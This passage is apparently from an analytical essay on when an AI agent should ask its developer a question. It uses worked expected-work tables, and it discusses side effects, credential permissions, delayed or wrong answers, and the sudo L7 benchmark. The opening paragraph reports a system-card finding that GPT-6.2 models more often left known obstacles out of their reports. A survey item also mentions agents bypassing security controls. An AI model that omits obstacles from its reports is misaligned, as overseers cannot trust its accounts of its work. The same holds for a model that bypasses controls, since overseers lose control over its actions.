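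Later releases give a mixed picture. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to be honest about obstacles. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model held back to meet safety standards. The same week, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next models in the series. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI compared the new models with released ones, so these results don't show how they compare with the cancelled model.

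### Asking as a third option

When the evidence contradicts a forecast, the agent can follow the forecast, rely on its own evidence or ask the developer again. Asking is worthwhile if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose again that the developer forecast 6 records, a seventh has just arrived and the total is equally likely to be 8 or 40. Building the tool still takes 10 units, with no side effects, and only the remaining work matters:

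| Plan from the seventh record | Work if the total is 8 | Work if the total is 40 | Expected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never build | 2 | 34 | 18 |
| Do two by hand, build if a ninth comes | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Ask, get a true answer, then choose | 2 | 10 | 6, plus the cost of asking |

Without asking, the best plan takes 7 units on average. With a true answer it takes 6, so asking is worthwhile only if the question itself adds less than 1 unit. The answer saves so little because the agent can learn the total itself by doing two more records by hand and seeing whether a ninth arrives. Asking saves that handwork if the total is 40 and saves nothing if it is 8.

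The value of the answer depends on the odds:

| Chance that the total is 8 | Best plan without asking | With a true answer | Asking pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 10 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

A question is most useful when the agent is undecided between two plans. This happens at 20%, where building now and doing two more by hand take the same expected work. At 90%, the answer would rarely change what the agent does.

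If the tool takes 10 units and the agent is unsure only between one short total and one long one, a true answer saves at most 2.5 units on average, a quarter of what the tool takes. It saves that much when the short total is 11 and both totals are equally likely. So an agent shouldn't interrupt a developer about the length of every small task.

Asking before the first record would be worth more if the developer could give a better answer at that point. Suppose the agent starts with a 60% chance of 6 records and a 20% chance each of 8 and 40. A true answer at the start would save 1.6 units on average, because if there were 40 records, the agent could build before doing any by hand. But the developer has just said 6 and would probably say it again. Once a seventh record arrives, the developer knows the figure was wrong and has a reason to look up the correct one.

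Asking about side effects can be much more useful than asking about the length of a task. Suppose the agent knows that 40 records are coming but not whether its tool will create work for other people. Building the tool takes 10 units, and guarding its credential will take other people either 0 or 60 units, with equal probability. The expected total is 40 units, the same as doing every record by hand. If the agent can find out first, it will build the tool when guarding takes 0 units and work by hand when it takes 60, which lowers the expected total to 25. Asking therefore saves an expected 15 units, and the agent could not have learned the answer by doing more records.

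These calculations apply only when the agent may act without asking. If the developer has told it to stay out of the customer database, the agent needs permission to use it, even if the answer would save little. The agent can still decide whether access is worth requesting.

### Interruptions, late replies and wrong answers

A question mostly burdens the developer, who has to stop other work, understand the situation and then pick up where they left off. That may take much longer than the agent would need to process two more records. If an interruption causes 2.5 units of disruption however many questions it contains, and each answer brings 1 unit of benefit, one question isn't worth sending alone but three are worth sending together. An agent with several doubts should therefore collect them, if it can keep working safely in the meantime.

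People seem to mind unnecessary questions less than most other failures. In the survey for *Babysitting AI Agents*, users gave needless requests for permission an average severity of 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control. Each average comes from only about 15 people, who judged written scenarios. Someone who has answered thirty such requests in a day might rate the next one as more severe. They might also approve it without reading it, in which case the agent learns nothing from the approval, as in the off-switch game when the human decides at random.

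A reply also becomes less useful if the agent keeps working before it arrives. If the developer answers after one more record, a correct answer saves 0.5 units instead of 1. After two more records it saves nothing, because the agent will already know whether there is a ninth. Stopping to wait avoids this loss but delays the job, perhaps until the next morning. The agent should usually carry on by hand if it asked only about the length of the task. If it asked for permission, it can do other permitted work in the meantime, but it shouldn't treat silence as consent.

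Tests of agents often leave out this exchange. In *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), experienced software engineers wrote 60 deliberately vague requests, ten of which rest on a false premise. Agents have to notice dangers that the request doesn't mention and avoid unnecessary work. The best model passed 52% of its attempts, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 19%. Nobody answers questions during an attempt, so an agent can ask only in its final report. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents recognise a problem with a request, but not whether they ask at the right moment or use the reply well.

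The developer's second answer may also be wrong. In the 8-or-40 example, suppose the developer is equally likely to be right whether the total is 8 or 40. If the answer is "8", the agent does two more by hand and builds if a ninth arrives, as it would have done without asking. If the answer is "40", building at once is better only if such answers are right more than 80% of the time. Below that, the answer never changes what the agent does, so it is worth nothing. At 90%, it is worth half a unit.

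An agent that fully trusts the answer can do worse than one that never asks. Suppose it is told "8" and then refuses to build, however many more records arrive. If answers are right 90% of the time, its expected work is 7.6 units plus whatever asking adds, compared with 7 for an agent that doesn't ask. The answer is another forecast, so the agent should be as ready to drop it as it was to drop the first forecast.

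The developer's two answers may also come from the same source. If the 6 came from a misread spreadsheet, a developer asked "are you sure?" may only reread the same cell. The agent would do better to say that a seventh record has come and ask how many lines the customer's order has. If the developer can't find an exact number, the agent only needs to know whether there will be more than 16 in all, because building at the seventh record saves work only if there are.

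A developer may honestly give permission without having the authority to give it. If the agent asks to use another team's credential, the developer may say yes because it will speed up the job. The developer can accept downsides for their own project, but the other team will have to guard the credential, so the agent also needs that team's permission unless the developer has the authority to decide for them.
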